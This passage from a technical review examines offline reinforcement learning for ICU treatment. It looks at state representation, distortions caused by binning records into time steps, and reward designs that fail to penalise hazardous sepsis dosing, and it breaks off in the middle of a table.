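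Feeding the measurements directly into a neural network removes the clusters but does not add the missing history. Killian, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study of Representation Learning for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, found that most earlier medical studies had built the state from a single time step. *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* (2026) still uses a snapshot of 30 numbers. Its network learns which numbers to weight most heavily, but weighting cannot recover a trend that the snapshot omits.

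Past treatment matters as much as past measurements. A mean arterial pressure of 65 mmHg is reassuring in a patient on no vasopressor but alarming in one who needs a high dose to reach it. Gottesman and colleagues conclude that whether a model needs the last vasopressor dose, the cumulative dose or every dose separately depends on the clinical problem.

Other quantities are missing because nobody can measure them well at the bedside. Sepsis care depends on judging whether a patient needs more fluid, but the chart contains only indirect signs of this. One sign is central venous pressure, which can also rise because the heart pumps poorly or a ventilator raises the pressure in the chest. A patient who needs fluid and one who has had too much can therefore have the same reading. The 33 measurements that Killian and colleagues used leave out central venous pressure, urine output and fluid balance.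 Their models can learn about earlier fluids only from the five broad dose levels in the recorded treatments.

Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, simulated sepsis patients with four vital signs, including glucose. A fifth of the patients had diabetes, which made their glucose fluctuate. Patients went home once all four signs were normal and treatment had stopped. The simulated doctors could see everything and treated almost optimally, but the researchers removed glucose and diabetes from the 1,000 records before learning a policy. In one case they examined, the policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The other three signs were normal, and most patients in that visible state had gone home soon after treatment stopped. On new simulated patients, the policy did worse than the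 doctors, although weighted importance sampling (WIS) had estimated that it would do better.

Many of the numbers in a state are guesses. Böck and colleagues dropped features with more than 90% of their values missing, but 39% of the values in the remaining 53 features were still missing. They filled the gaps with values from similar patients. Liu and colleagues carried the last reading forward, or used the population average if there was none. If a patient's lactate was 2 at six in the morning and has since risen to 5 without a new test, the state at noon still contains a 2, as it would if the patient's lactate really were 2.

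A missing value can also be informative, because doctors often skip a test when they do not expect a worrying result. Filling in the value removes that information unless the state also records that it was missing. *medR* (2026) partly does this by adding the time since the last observation to the state. A model can then treat old information differently from new, but the state still does not show what has happened since that observation.

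### Learning a summary of the history

Designers can add old measurements by hand, but they have to decide how far back to go. The alternative is an encoder, a neural network that compresses the whole chart so far into a short list of numbers, z, which then serves as the state. A recurrent encoder updates this summary at each step k from the previous summary, the new measurements o and the last treatment a:

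zₖ = f(zₖ₋₁, oₖ, aₖ₋₁)

*Approximate Information State for Approximate Planning and Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Sinha and colleagues, 2022) provides the theory behind one version. It defines an information state as a summary that can be updated in this way and is sufficient to calculate the expected reward and predict the next observation. An approximate information state meets these conditions approximately. Sun and Tang trained such an encoder for sepsis alongside two other networks, called decoders. One decoder reconstructs the current measurements from the encoder's output, z, and the other predicts the next measurements from z and the treatment. Training adjusts all three networks to make the recorded measurements as probable as possible. Q-learning can then use z in place of the raw measurements.

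In the worked example, the improving patient's next pressure will probably be above 60 and the deteriorating patient's below it. An encoder that gave both patients the same summary would have to make the same prediction for both, given the same treatment. Including the trend in the summary reduces prediction error, so training tends to give the two patients different summaries.

Recurrent encoders of this kind work in fixed steps, whereas hospital staff take measurements at irregular times. An encoder based on a controlled differential equation (CDE) treats the record as continuous. It first draws a smooth curve through the readings of each measurement, then lets the summary change as the curves change:

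dz = f(z) do

Here do is the change in all the measurements over an instant, and f(z) is a learned grid of weights that determines how far each change moves each number in the summary. A rising lactate moves the summary by an amount that depends on the patient's condition so far, while a steady lactate does not change the summary. A numerical solver adds up these small movements between one decision and the next, and a decoder again predicts the next measurements.

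### Evidence from sepsis records

Killian and colleagues compared seven encoders on 19,418 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III. Six were recurrent or used differential equations, and the seventh, a plain autoencoder, had no memory of earlier steps. They trained each encoder to predict the next measurements, then learned a policy from the encoder's summaries. The method they used to learn the policy considers only treatments doctors were reasonably likely to give.

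Using history improved the predictions only slightly, from a mean squared error of 0.480 for the encoder without memory to 0.465 for the best encoder. The CDE encoder had a higher error than both, at 0.489, yet its policy had by far the highest WIS estimate. The encoder with the lowest error led to a worse policy than the autoencoder. On this evidence, prediction error is a poor guide to which summary will produce the better policy, at least when policies are judged by WIS. The team had already grouped the data into 4-hour steps and filled the gaps, so the comparison did not test the CDE encoder on the irregular readings it was designed for.

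The summaries had almost no average correlation with three standard scores of illness severity, including SOFA. This average may hide a relationship, because some numbers in a summary may rise with severity while others fall. Killian and colleagues then changed the training loss to reward correlation with the scores. The correlations rose to between about 0.3 and 0.7, but neither the predictions nor the policies improved.

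Gao (2025), in *Stable CDE Autoencoders with Acuity Regularization for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, attributes that disappointing result to unstable training. If training of a CDE encoder goes on too long, the solver can lose track of the learned equation, and the errors on the training and validation data rise together. (In ordinary overfitting, only the validation error rises.) Gao used the same group of patients and the loss

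L = prediction error − λ × (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃)

where each ρ is the correlation between the summary and one severity score, and λ sets how much these correlations count. Training stopped once the validation error was near its minimum, the loss had stayed almost flat for 30 passes through the data, and the correlation with severity had passed 0.7.

| Encoder | WIS estimate of the resulting policy |
|---|---|
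| Stopped early, with the severity term | 0.9195 |
| Stopped early, without the severity term | 0.6381 |
| Trained too long, with the severity term | 0.00000032 |
| Stopped early, with the severity term and a cap on the size of each training update | 0.6547 |

Gao suggests that the cap did harm because a sudden deterioration requires a large update, which the cap prevents. If so, a routine measure for stabilising training can block the updates that matter most for safety.

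The WIS figures are hard to believe. The reward was +1 for survival and −1 for death, and 9.2% of patients died, so without discounting the recorded care averages about 0.82. The best policy's 0.92 would mean a mortality of 4%, and the 0.64 without the severity term would mean 18%. Changing the encoder's loss is unlikely to affect real patients that much. Gao also chose the settings by their WIS estimates and reported the estimates on validation patients, which favours high values. The near-zero result is more likely to mean that hardly any recorded patient had any weight than that the policy would kill half its patients, because the second explanation requires survivors and deaths to balance almost perfectly.

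Gao's experiments show that the same encoder can produce very different policies depending on when training stops. They are weaker evidence that tying the encoder's summary to severity makes treatment safer, because neither Gao nor Killian and colleagues counted hazardous recommendations, such as leaving low blood pressure untreated. Dosing also depends on more than severity, since a patient short of fluid and one overloaded with it can have the same SOFA score.

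### What a good prediction can leave out

An encoder keeps information that reduces its average prediction error, so it can lose the warning signs of rare dangers, which contribute little to that average. Suppose a patient's blood pressure is about to collapse in 2% of steps, and losing the warning signs adds one unit to the encoder's squared error for blood pressure in those steps. Averaged over all steps and 33 measurements, the error rises by 0.02 / 33, or about 0.0006. In the comparison by Killian and colleagues, the error of a basic recurrent encoder varied by about 0.002 between training runs that differed only in their random start, so a developer could not detect the missing warning signs from the overall error.

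Subramanian and colleagues require an information state to predict the expected reward as well as the measurements. Sun and Tang's two decoders predict only measurements, and *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (2021) also trained its sepsis encoder without the reward. In most sepsis studies the reward depends on survival, which is not among the measurements. The summary may therefore omit something that barely affects the next four hours but strongly affects survival, such as slowly accumulating fluid. Adding a decoder for the reward would address this directly, but it would have little to learn from because each record has only one outcome, at the end.

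Gottesman and colleagues advise asking clinicians whether the state looks reasonable for the decision. A doctor reading a list of features can notice that urine output is missing. This check is harder when the state is a learned summary, because a doctor can tell little from the 64 unlabelled numbers that Gao's best encoder produces.

Adding information to the state leaves less data for each combination of state and treatment. Liu and colleagues had 335,703 recorded steps, 200 states and 30 treatments, or an average of about 56 steps per combination. One extra yes-or-no feature would halve that to 28. Defining the state as the current cluster plus the previous one would give 40,000 possible states and an average of 0.28 steps per combination. Many of those pairs would never occur, which would leave more data for the rest, but the shortage would be worst for uncommon treatments in very ill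 patients, where a wrong Q-value is most dangerous.

The diabetes data show the same trade-off. Shi and colleagues learned policies from states that covered between one and ten hours and estimated their values with FQE. The estimate rose from −90.8 with one hour of history to −52.6 with four, the length they had selected with their test. Longer histories did no better, and the estimate was −59.6 with ten hours. With only six patients, the differences among the longer histories may be noise, but the gain from the first few hours is much larger.

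## How dividing the record into time steps distorts cause and effect

A longer history helps only if its events are in the right order, and the usual way of preparing a chart can misorder them. Hospital staff act at irregular times, but researchers generally divide the chart into equal windows, like the AI Clinician's 4-hour steps, with one set of measurements and one treatment in each. This practice is called binning or temporal resampling. Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026), in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, reviewed 50 healthcare studies that used offline reinforcement learning and found that 43 had resampled their data. Window lengths ranged from ten minutes to six months, and about a third of the studies used four hours.

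The dataset treats everything inside a time window as simultaneous. Suppose a patient has a mean arterial pressure of 50 mmHg at 12:20, starts norepinephrine at 12:30 and has a pressure of 75 mmHg at 13:00. If the window runs from 12:00 to 16:00, all three events go into the same row, and the model cannot recover their order. The designer has to decide how the measurements in a row relate to the treatments in it, and both common choices cause problems.

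### State and treatment from the same window

The AI Clinician, as Sun and Tang describe it, takes the state and the action from the same 4-hour window. The state can therefore include readings that the treatment had already changed. *Off by a beat*, a 2026 paper by Tang, Yao and colleagues, examines this misalignment in sepsis models. Frost and colleagues cite the paper for the risk of look-ahead bias, in which a model learns from information that clinicians didn't have when they chose the dose.

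An invented example shows how this could make a policy unsafe. A hundred patients have a blood pressure of 50 at the start of a window and receive norepinephrine a few minutes later. In 80 of them the pressure soon rises, so their average for the window is above 65, and 10% of these patients die. In the other 20 the drug fails, the average stays near 50, and 60% die. In total, 20 of the 100 treated patients die. Among similar patients who get no norepinephrine, the pressure stays near 50 and 40% die, so the drug halves mortality.

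The model, however, groups patients by their window averages. The only treated patients with an average near 50 are the 20 in whom the drug failed, and 60% of them died, compared with 40% of the untreated. The model would therefore recommend withholding norepinephrine from a patient with a pressure of 50, much like the first hazardous decision that Festor and colleagues list.

### Shifted windows and reversed order

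The recommended remedy is to form the state from the measurements in one window and the action from the treatments in the next, as Sun and Tang do. Every reading in the state then comes before the treatment, which removes the look-ahead bias. But doctors can react to a reading within the same window, and their treatment is then paired with an earlier state that doesn't include that reading.

Take a patient on an insulin infusion whose glucose was steady at 8 mmol/L all morning, on 2 units of insulin an hour.

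| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:30 | Glucose 8 |
| 13:00 | Glucose 16 |
| 13:15 | Nurse raises insulin from 2 to 6 units an hour |
| 14:30 | Glucose 12 |
| 15:30 | Glucose 8 |

For the window from noon to four o'clock, the average glucose is 11 and the time-weighted average insulin rate is 4.75 units an hour. With shifted windows, the state for this decision is the morning's glucose of 8, the action is 4.75 units an hour, and the next state is a glucose of 11. The patient's glucose had doubled before the insulin was raised, and the insulin brought it back down. But the binned record shows somebody more than doubling the insulin of a patient with acceptable glucose, and the glucose then going up.

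Frost and colleagues measured how often this happens in real records. They searched the MIMIC-IV records of 12,238 intensive care patients on insulin infusions for adjustments made within four hours after an abnormal glucose reading. They found 39,342 increases in insulin, a median of 14 minutes after a reading above 10 mmol/L, and 2,049 reductions or stops, a median of 8 minutes after a reading below 3.9 mmol/L. Over 70% of these pairs fell inside a single window, where shifting reverses their order. The share was already high with 1-hour windows and rose with wider ones.

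A simple calculation gives much the same result. If the window boundaries fall at random, a reading and a response separated by a delay d, shorter than the window length W, land in the same window with probability 1 − d/W. For a delay of 14 minutes, this is 77% with 1-hour windows and 94% with 4-hour windows. Reversal is more likely when the response is quicker, so the binned record is least reliable about emergencies that staff handled promptly.

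Reversed pairs push the model's estimates in one direction, so they matter more than random noise would. Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Discretizing Logged Interaction Data Biases Learning for Decision-Making*, describe the problem as a form of confounding. The reading of 16 influenced both the insulin dose and the readings that followed, but the recorded state omits it. Patients whose insulin was increased therefore tend to have higher glucose afterwards than patients in the same recorded state whose insulin stayed the same, and a model tends to attribute the difference to the insulin.

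Schulam and Saria tested this on simulated data. They modelled a quantity that moves like a weight on a spring, with an action that pushes it up. They kept a random fifth of the measurements and made the action more likely when recent measurements were low, much as doctors give norepinephrine when blood pressure is low. They then averaged the measurements over windows of 10, 20 or 25 steps and estimated the effect of the action, giving the model the true value of everything else.

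When the action did not depend on the measurements, every estimate was accurate. As the dependence grew stronger, wide windows biased the estimates, and with windows of 20 and 25 steps the models wrongly learned that the action lowered the quantity. This happened even though only the measurements were averaged and every action kept its original time. A continuous-time model, which used each measurement at its actual time, got the effect right. The simulation is a toy, but it shows that averaging did harm only because the treatment responded to the measurements, as treatment nearly always does in intensive care.

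Binning the data therefore introduces one of two errors. Using the same window for state and treatment puts the effects of the treatment into the state, while shifting the windows leaves the reason for the treatment out of the state. Shorter windows reduce both errors, but they have to be very short. By the formula above, 15-minute windows would still reverse about 7% of responses with a 14-minute delay. An 80-hour record would then have 320 steps instead of 20, and most of them would contain no dose change.

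### Hidden episodes and merged decisions

Averaging can also remove a dangerous episode from the record. If a patient has a mean arterial pressure of 45 at one half-hourly reading and 70 at the other seven in a 4-hour window, the average is 66.9. That is above the usual target of 65, so the patient appears to need no help. Frost and colleagues counted how many abnormal glucose readings in MIMIC-IV fell in windows with a normal average, and found that averaging hid a significant number of both high and low episodes. A policy trained on such data has little chance to learn what leads to these episodes. If the designer also calculates the reward from the averages, a treatment that causes a hidden episode is not penalized for it.

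Merging distorts treatments in a similar way. Suppose a nurse runs insulin at 8 units an hour for one hour, stops it for two hours because glucose is falling fast, and restarts it at 4 units an hour for the last hour. The average over the four hours is 3 units an hour, a rate the patient never received. The model will attribute whatever happened next to a steady 3 units an hour, and the merged record will omit the decision to stop the insulin, which was probably the most important decision in those four hours.

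Sepsis models usually record the highest vasopressor dose in a window instead of the average. This is also misleading, because ten minutes of norepinephrine at 0.5 µg/kg/min count the same as four hours of it. A model can then attribute good or bad outcomes to the top dose when patients received it only briefly, and when it recommends that dose, it doesn't specify how long to give it.

### A trial on virtual patients

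Real records can show that binning distorts the data, but not what the resulting policy would do to patients. Of the 50 studies in the review, only three tested their policy prospectively in people, while 45 relied wholly on retrospective evaluation and two used a simulator. Frost and colleagues list the three prospective studies as trials in type 2 diabetes, Parkinson's disease and incontinence after prostate surgery, so none involved fluids or vasopressors.

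Frost and colleagues therefore ran a trial in a simulator of type 1 diabetes that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts as a substitute for animal studies. They used 30 virtual patients (10 adults, 10 adolescents and 10 children), with 18 for training, 6 for validation and 6 for the final test. Each episode lasted up to 48 hours and ended early if glucose fell below 0.6 mmol/L or rose above 33.3 mmol/L. They altered the simulator so that the time between insulin decisions varied randomly from ten minutes to two hours.

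A reinforcement learning agent that had practised in the simulator played the part of the clinician. The researchers deliberately stopped its training at about 70–80% of its best performance, to leave room for improvement, and recorded 10 million steps of its care. They then prepared the same record in several ways:

- unprocessed, with each decision lasting as long as it really had;
- interpolated, with a dose held for an hour rewritten as six separate 10-minute decisions;
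- binned into 2-hour or 4-hour windows, with the state taken from the window before the action.

They trained three algorithms on each version, 50 times each. Behavioural cloning imitates the recorded decisions. Implicit Q-learning and conservative Q-learning search for better decisions but are designed to stay close to the recorded ones.

Both Q-learning methods clearly outperformed the simulated clinician when trained on the unprocessed record. Their results got worse with interpolation, worse again with 2-hour windows and worst with 4-hour windows. Every agent trained on 4-hour windows did worse than the clinician whose decisions it had learned from, and performance fell by as much as 60% relative to unprocessed data. After resampling, only the agents that used implicit Q-learning on interpolated data outperformed the clinician, and they did so modestly.

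With binned data, the share of behavioural cloning episodes that ended early because of extreme glucose approached 100%. This result is the most informative because behavioural cloning doesn't estimate Q-values, so overestimated values can't explain the failure. The method was only meant to copy a reasonably competent clinician, but the binned record no longer described what that clinician had done.

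Retrospective evaluation did not reveal these problems. The researchers estimated each Q-learning agent's value with FQE, trained on the same version of the data as the agent. The estimates were reasonably accurate for agents trained on unprocessed or interpolated data. For agents trained on binned data, FQE predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times as high as the agents achieved in the simulator. If binning makes a harmful dose look beneficial, the dose will also look beneficial in an evaluation that uses the binned record.

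The size of the loss may be different in a hospital. Frost and colleagues point out that their simulated patients have few measurements, so losing information may affect them more than real patients, who have dozens. The simulated decision times were also random, whereas doctors return sooner to a patient who is getting worse. They tested only model-free algorithms, which learn values or decisions without first modelling how patients change, so the results may not apply to designs like the AI Clinician's.

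The trial also leaves open which distortion lowered performance. Intervals between decisions averaged 65 minutes, so a 4-hour window merged nearly four decisions, besides reversing the order of some events and hiding others. The researchers tested the 4-hour agents with the irregular intervals and with decisions every ten minutes, but never with decisions every four hours, so some of the loss must come from using a policy at a pace it was not trained for. This is a fair test of how the policy would be used, since doctors in a real ward would not keep to a 4-hour schedule either, but it does not isolate the effect of reversed order.

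### Shorter steps in sepsis

If long time steps cause the harm, shorter ones should produce better sepsis policies. Sun and Tang tested this by training policies with 1, 2, 4 and 8-hour steps on the same 18,377 intensive care stays from MIMIC-III. They scaled the fluid levels to the length of the step, so the second-highest level, for example, always meant 250 to 500 mL an hour.

Like Killian and colleagues, they considered only treatments that doctors were reasonably likely to give. They tried two ways of estimating the clinician policy. The first looked up what doctors had done in the most similar recorded states and stayed fixed during training. The second was a neural network trained at the same time as the Q-values.

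Policies with different time steps are hard to compare because each is learned from a different version of the data. Sun and Tang handled this by converting treatments from one step length to the other. To test a 4-hour policy on hourly data, they repeated its treatment for four steps. To test an hourly policy on 4-hour data, they took its first choice and assumed the policy would make the same choice for the rest of the window, since the data no longer contained the states in between.

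The table gives the results on hourly data. The reward was 100 for survival and zero for death, so the values can be read as estimated survival percentages. The clinicians' value was 94.09.

| Policy's time step | Fixed estimate: WIS | Fixed estimate: ESS | Neural network: WIS | Neural network: ESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 | 48 | 95.7 | 160 |
| 2 hours | 96.3 | 47 | 93.8 | 68 |
| 4 hours | 97.6 | 26 | 90.6 | 30 |
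| 8 hours | 93.3 | 50 | 96.4 | 16 |

With the fixed estimate, the 1-hour and 2-hour policies had higher values than the 8-hour policy at a similar effective sample size (ESS). The 4-hour policy had the highest value, but its ESS was equivalent to only 26 patients. With the neural network, the value fell as steps lengthened from one hour to four, then jumped at eight hours, where the ESS was 16 patients. Across all their tests, Sun and Tang concluded that 1-hour and 2-hour steps with the fixed estimate gave the best and most stable results.

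This is weak support for shorter steps. In the fixed setup, the 95% confidence intervals for the 2-hour policy (94.1 to 98.0) and the 8-hour policy (91.6 to 96.4) overlap considerably. On 4-hour data, the 1, 2 and 4-hour policies in that setup had WIS estimates within 0.05 points of each other and identical FQE estimates. Shorter steps also make WIS less reliable because they add decisions to each record. Among the candidate policies on the validation data, the ESS reached over 350 with 8-hour steps but about 80 with 1-hour steps.

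Sun and Tang had to evaluate every policy on binned records, including the hourly ones. Frost and colleagues found in simulation that evaluating on binned data can hide the damage binning does, and if that result applies to sepsis, Sun and Tang's evaluation could have missed some of it. Their study shows that the length of the time step changes which policy training produces and how good that policy appears. It can't show how much the 4-hour step harms patients. A count of hazardous recommendations might have been more informative, but Sun and Tang did not report one. They do report that the learned policies distributed treatments very differently from the clinicians, which they say may limit the policies' clinical use.

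### Keeping the natural intervals

An alternative is not to divide the record at all. A semi-Markov decision process allows the time between decisions to vary, and Fatemi, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare*, show how to adapt nearly any offline method based on Q-values to it. The Q-learning update becomes

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × [ ρ + γᵏ × max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

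Here k is the time until the next decision, and ρ is the discounted sum of the rewards during that time. When every interval is one step long, this is the ordinary update.

Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.99 per hour and two treatments both lead to a state worth 60, one after an hour and the other after twelve. The semi-Markov targets are 0.99 × 60 = 59.4 and 0.99¹² × 60 = 53.2, so the faster treatment is better. A method that counted each decision as one step would give both treatments a target of 59.4. Three of the 50 studies in the review by Frost and colleagues made this mistake by treating irregular visits as evenly spaced. Only one, on warfarin, modelled the irregular timing.

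Warfarin prevents strokes by slowing blood clotting, and doctors adjust the dose to keep a clotting measure, the INR, between 2 and 3. Fatemi and colleagues used records of 28,444 patients from four trials. The time between clinic visits ranged from one day to three months and averaged 23 days, so no single window length suited the data. Weekly windows would have merged the early visits, which were often a day or two apart. The researchers instead tried daily steps and interpolated the INR for the days between visits.

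The daily policy mostly recommended leaving the dose unchanged. A 23-day gap between visits contains one real decision, but daily resampling adds 22 invented "no change" decisions, which then dominate the data. A policy that rarely adjusts warfarin would leave some patients at risk of a stroke and others at risk of bleeding. The semi-Markov version of the same algorithm raised and lowered the dose in roughly the same proportions as the clinicians, with a slight preference for increases. This makes it more plausible, but the comparison covers only how often each policy changed the dose, not whether patients would have spent more time in the target range.

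Fatemi and colleagues also tried the simpler fix of adding time to the state. Training error rose and training almost never converged, which they attribute to spreading limited data over too many distinct states.

Interpolation caused similar problems for Frost and colleagues in the diabetes simulator. An agent trained on 10-minute decisions can choose a high insulin dose because, in its training data, the dose could be lowered ten minutes later. If the next decision comes after two hours, the patient receives that dose for twelve times as long. But the interpolated agents also did worse than expected when they could adjust insulin every ten minutes. Frost and colleagues suspect that with twelve decisions instead of one, small errors are more likely to build up until the patient reaches a state that the data don't cover.

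Semi-Markov methods still need some information about what happens between decisions. The reward for warfarin depends on how many days the INR was in range, which Fatemi and colleagues had to estimate by drawing a straight line between readings from successive visits. With a reward only for survival, no such estimate is needed, because every reward before the end of the record is zero.

In sepsis, the harder problem is defining what counts as a decision. A clinic visit is a decision even if the dose stays the same, and the diabetes simulator logged every decision its clinician made. An intensive care chart shows when a nurse changed the rate of a norepinephrine pump, but often not when a doctor assessed the patient and chose not to change it. If the designer counts only changes as decisions, the data will contain no deliberately held doses, and the policy may learn to change the dose at every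 opportunity. If the designer counts every new measurement as a decision, held doses will fill the record, as they did in the daily warfarin data.

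## Rewards too coarse to tell safe treatment from unsafe

A patient record does not show which treatments were good, even if it keeps every event in order. Training uses the reward to score treatments, so it does not penalize a policy for a harm that the reward leaves out. The simplest reward in sepsis research is terminal, such as the AI Clinician's ±100, and depends only on whether the patient lived. *medR* still includes this reward among its baselines.

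### Two courses with the same return

Suppose two patients receive norepinephrine over 24 hours, at these doses in µg/kg/min.

| Hours | 0–4 | 4–8 | 8–12 | 12–16 | 16–20 | 20–24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual course | 0 | 0.04 | 0.135 | 0.135 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Abrupt course | 0 | 0.786 | 0 | 0.786 | 0 | 0 |

Both patients live, so each course of treatment receives a reward of +100 at the sixth step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the return from the first step is 0.99⁵ × 100 = 95.1 for both. The abrupt course contains four changes above 0.75, the threshold beyond which Jia and colleagues treat a change as hazardous. The return would still be 95.1 if those changes had injured the patient's kidneys or disturbed the heart rhythm.

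A survival reward penalizes abrupt dosing only through the deaths it causes. If abrupt dosing killed two more patients in every hundred, the average return would fall by about 0.02 × 200 × 0.951, or 3.8 points. With unlimited data, a policy would learn to avoid such dosing.

Hospital data are too limited to reveal two extra deaths per hundred patients. The records that Liu and colleagues used contain about 56 steps for each combination of state and treatment. If 13% of patients die, a death rate based on 56 patients has a standard error of 4.5 percentage points, and the difference between two such rates has a standard error of over 6 points. Reducing the standard error of the difference to one point would take about 2,300 patients per treatment in a given state.

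This calculation also assumes that the patients' other treatments don't matter, but a patient may have 18 dosing decisions and only one outcome. If a patient gets a dangerous dose on the first night and survives because of good care on the second, the survival still counts as a success for the dangerous dose. Reinforcement learning researchers call this the credit assignment problem. Q-learning's step-by-step updates solve it only partly, because they rely on later Q-values that are estimated from the same few deaths.

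Results from Liu and colleagues suggest that a survival reward can do little to distinguish between treatment policies. They valued several policies by the Q-values of the treatments each would choose in patients' first states. A policy of giving no vasopressor and the lowest fluid level scored about the same as the clinicians, with no significant difference. The bias against treatment that they found in mixed states may partly explain this.

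### Intermediate rewards from SOFA and lactate

The usual remedy is to score the patient's progress at every step as well. In their second paper, Raghu and colleagues used

r = C₀ × [SOFA unchanged and above 0] + C₁ × (change in SOFA) + C₂ × tanh(change in lactate)

The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. The tanh function is close to its input for small changes and levels off at 1 or −1 for large ones. After trying several values, the team chose C₀ = −0.025, C₁ = −0.125 and C₂ = −2, with a terminal reward of +15 or −15.

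If a patient's SOFA score falls from 8 to 7 in one step and lactate falls from 4.0 to 3.5, the SOFA term is −0.125 × (−1) = 0.125 and the lactate term is −2 × tanh(−0.5) = 0.92. The total is 1.05, or 7% of the reward for survival. Most of it comes from lactate, because this half-unit fall adds about as much reward as a seven-point fall in SOFA. In many steps, the largest part of the reward therefore depends on a filled-in lactate value.

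Raghu and colleagues kept the constants small and capped the lactate term with tanh so that the intermediate rewards would not outweigh the terminal one. The cap limits the lactate reward for each step but not the total over a stay. If lactate falls from 6 to 2 in one step, the term adds 2.0 points. If it falls by 0.5 in each of eight steps, the term adds 7.4 points in total, so the reward favours the slower recovery.

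The reward can even favour a patient who gets worse first. A sudden rise in lactate from 2 to 6 subtracts 2.0 points, but if the lactate then takes 32 hours to come down, the patient gains 5.4 points overall, ignoring discounting, while a patient whose lactate stays at 2 gains nothing. Survival and death are 30 points apart, so 5.4 points count as much as an 18-percentage-point rise in the chance of survival. Nobody has shown that a policy exploited this, and doctors can't control lactate so precisely, but the formula is still in use. *medDreamer* (2025) has the same three terms, with weights set by clinicians.

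The intermediate reward also leaves out the dose. The policy that made sudden vasopressor changes in 35% of patients had learned from this formula, so intermediate rewards alone did not prevent such changes.

### When treatment changes the score

Dose does enter the reward indirectly, through SOFA. The score sums points for six organ systems, and *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the cardiovascular points depend on the vasopressor dose. In the original SOFA, a patient with a mean arterial pressure below 70 mmHg and no vasopressor gets 1 point. A patient on norepinephrine gets 3 points at doses up to 0.1 µg/kg/min and 4 points at any higher dose.

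This makes sense as a measure of illness, since a patient who needs norepinephrine is sicker than one who doesn't, but as a reward it penalises treatment. *A value-based deep reinforcement learning model with human expertise* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2023) weights SOFA more heavily, giving 0.6 points for each one-point fall, and uses a terminal reward of ±24. The table shows both rewards for a patient with low blood pressure whose lactate and other organ scores stay the same.

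| Treatment in this step | Cardiovascular SOFA | Reward, Raghu and colleagues | Reward, Wu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low pressure left untreated | 1 → 1 | −0.025 | 0 |
| Norepinephrine started at 0.135 | 1 → 4 | −0.375 | −1.8 |
| Norepinephrine started at 0.786 | 1 → 4 | −0.375 | −1.8 |
| Norepinephrine stopped, pressure falls below 70 | 4 → 1 | +0.375 | +1.8 |

The last row describes one of the hazards that Jia and colleagues tested for, yet both rewards for it are positive. Under the second reward, where survival and death are 48 points apart, stopping the drug earns as much as raising the chance of survival by almost 4 percentage points. In the two middle rows, starting at the top dose is penalized no more than starting at a moderate one.

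Much of this bias cancels out over a whole stay, because the SOFA changes add up to the difference between the first and last scores. A patient who starts norepinephrine loses reward but regains it after coming off the drug. The bias remains for patients who are still on the drug when the record ends, and the records in the study by Raghu and colleagues stop at most 48 hours after the onset of sepsis. The penalty was also too weak to prevent the original policy of Jia and colleagues from recommending vasopressors far more often than clinicians gave them.

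Using a different severity score changes the bias but doesn't remove it. *ClinSDT* (2026) rewards a fall in SAPS-II, which assigns no points for vasopressors but up to 13 for low systolic blood pressure. A policy can therefore earn reward by raising blood pressure, regardless of the vasopressor dose required.

Other designers replace the score with a predicted risk of death. On the advice of clinical colleagues, *Improving counterfactual reasoning with kernelised dynamic mixing models* uses the log odds of dying in hospital as the cost at each step and sums it over the patient's future. Log odds are negative when the risk is below 50%. At a constant 10% risk, each step adds about −2.2, so ten steps total about −22 and five total about −11. Since a lower cost is better, the longer stay looks better unless the designer corrects for length.

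Liu and colleagues avoided this by rewarding the change in predicted risk, which adds up to the same total however long the patient stays. Their prediction model separated survivors from non-survivors better than SOFA did. They also trained a policy with the survival reward alone, so the two policies can be compared directly.

| Reward | Clinicians' treatments the model rejected | Average fluid recommended per 4 hours |
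|---|---|---|
| Survival only | 69.9% | 485 mL |
| Survival and change in predicted risk | 64.0% | 419 mL |

With the added reward, the policy recommended less fluid to patients without sepsis and gave the largest volumes less often to those with sepsis or septic shock. It also used vasopressors less often overall in both of these groups. Less fluid may be safer for a patient who already has too much and dangerous for one in shock, and the averages don't distinguish these cases. The model still rejected almost two thirds of doctors' treatment choices, so the finer reward changed the policy only modestly.

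### Which deaths to count

Designers also have to decide when a death counts. Jia and colleagues switched to counting deaths within 90 days to include patients who go home to die. If a patient leaves the hospital on day 12 and dies on day 20, a reward based on hospital survival scores every dose in the patient's record as part of a success.

In their first paper, Raghu and colleagues had based the reward on deaths in hospital for the opposite reason. The AI Clinician's designers had used deaths within 90 days, but Raghu and colleagues objected that unobserved factors can affect survival over that period. A patient may recover fully from sepsis and die of cancer on day 80, and a 90-day reward would penalize the doses that had worked.

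The choice between in-hospital and 90-day mortality changes the reward for many patients. In the cohort of Raghu and colleagues, 12.9% died in hospital, while 18.9% of the patients studied by Wu and colleagues died within 90 days. Both cohorts came from MIMIC-III but had different selection rules. Even so, deaths after discharge probably account for much of the gap. If the final reward is +15 for survival and −15 for death, counting one of these deaths lowers it by 30 points, far more than any intermediate reward in the same record.

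The longer period suits a policy that may cause lasting organ damage, and the shorter one reduces noise from events unrelated to the dosing. The reward is equally coarse with either period, because a patient who survives a hazardous dose still counts as a success.

### Rewards inferred from clinicians

The weights in these formulas are largely guesses, so some researchers try to learn them from the recorded treatments. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward under which those treatments would have been sensible choices. Yu and Huang (2023) applied it to 14,012 patients from MIMIC-III, with 1-hour steps, in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*.

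Yu and Huang took some candidate measurements from the diagnostic criteria for sepsis: SOFA, a short form called quick SOFA, mean arterial pressure and lactate. They then used a decision-tree method, which identified two more as the strongest influences on mortality: the oxygen pressure in arterial blood and prothrombin time, which measures how long blood takes to clot. They rewarded changes in different combinations of these measurements, learned the weights from the data, and estimated mortality under each resulting policy.

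| Measurements in the reward | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|
| SOFA, quick SOFA | 14.5% |
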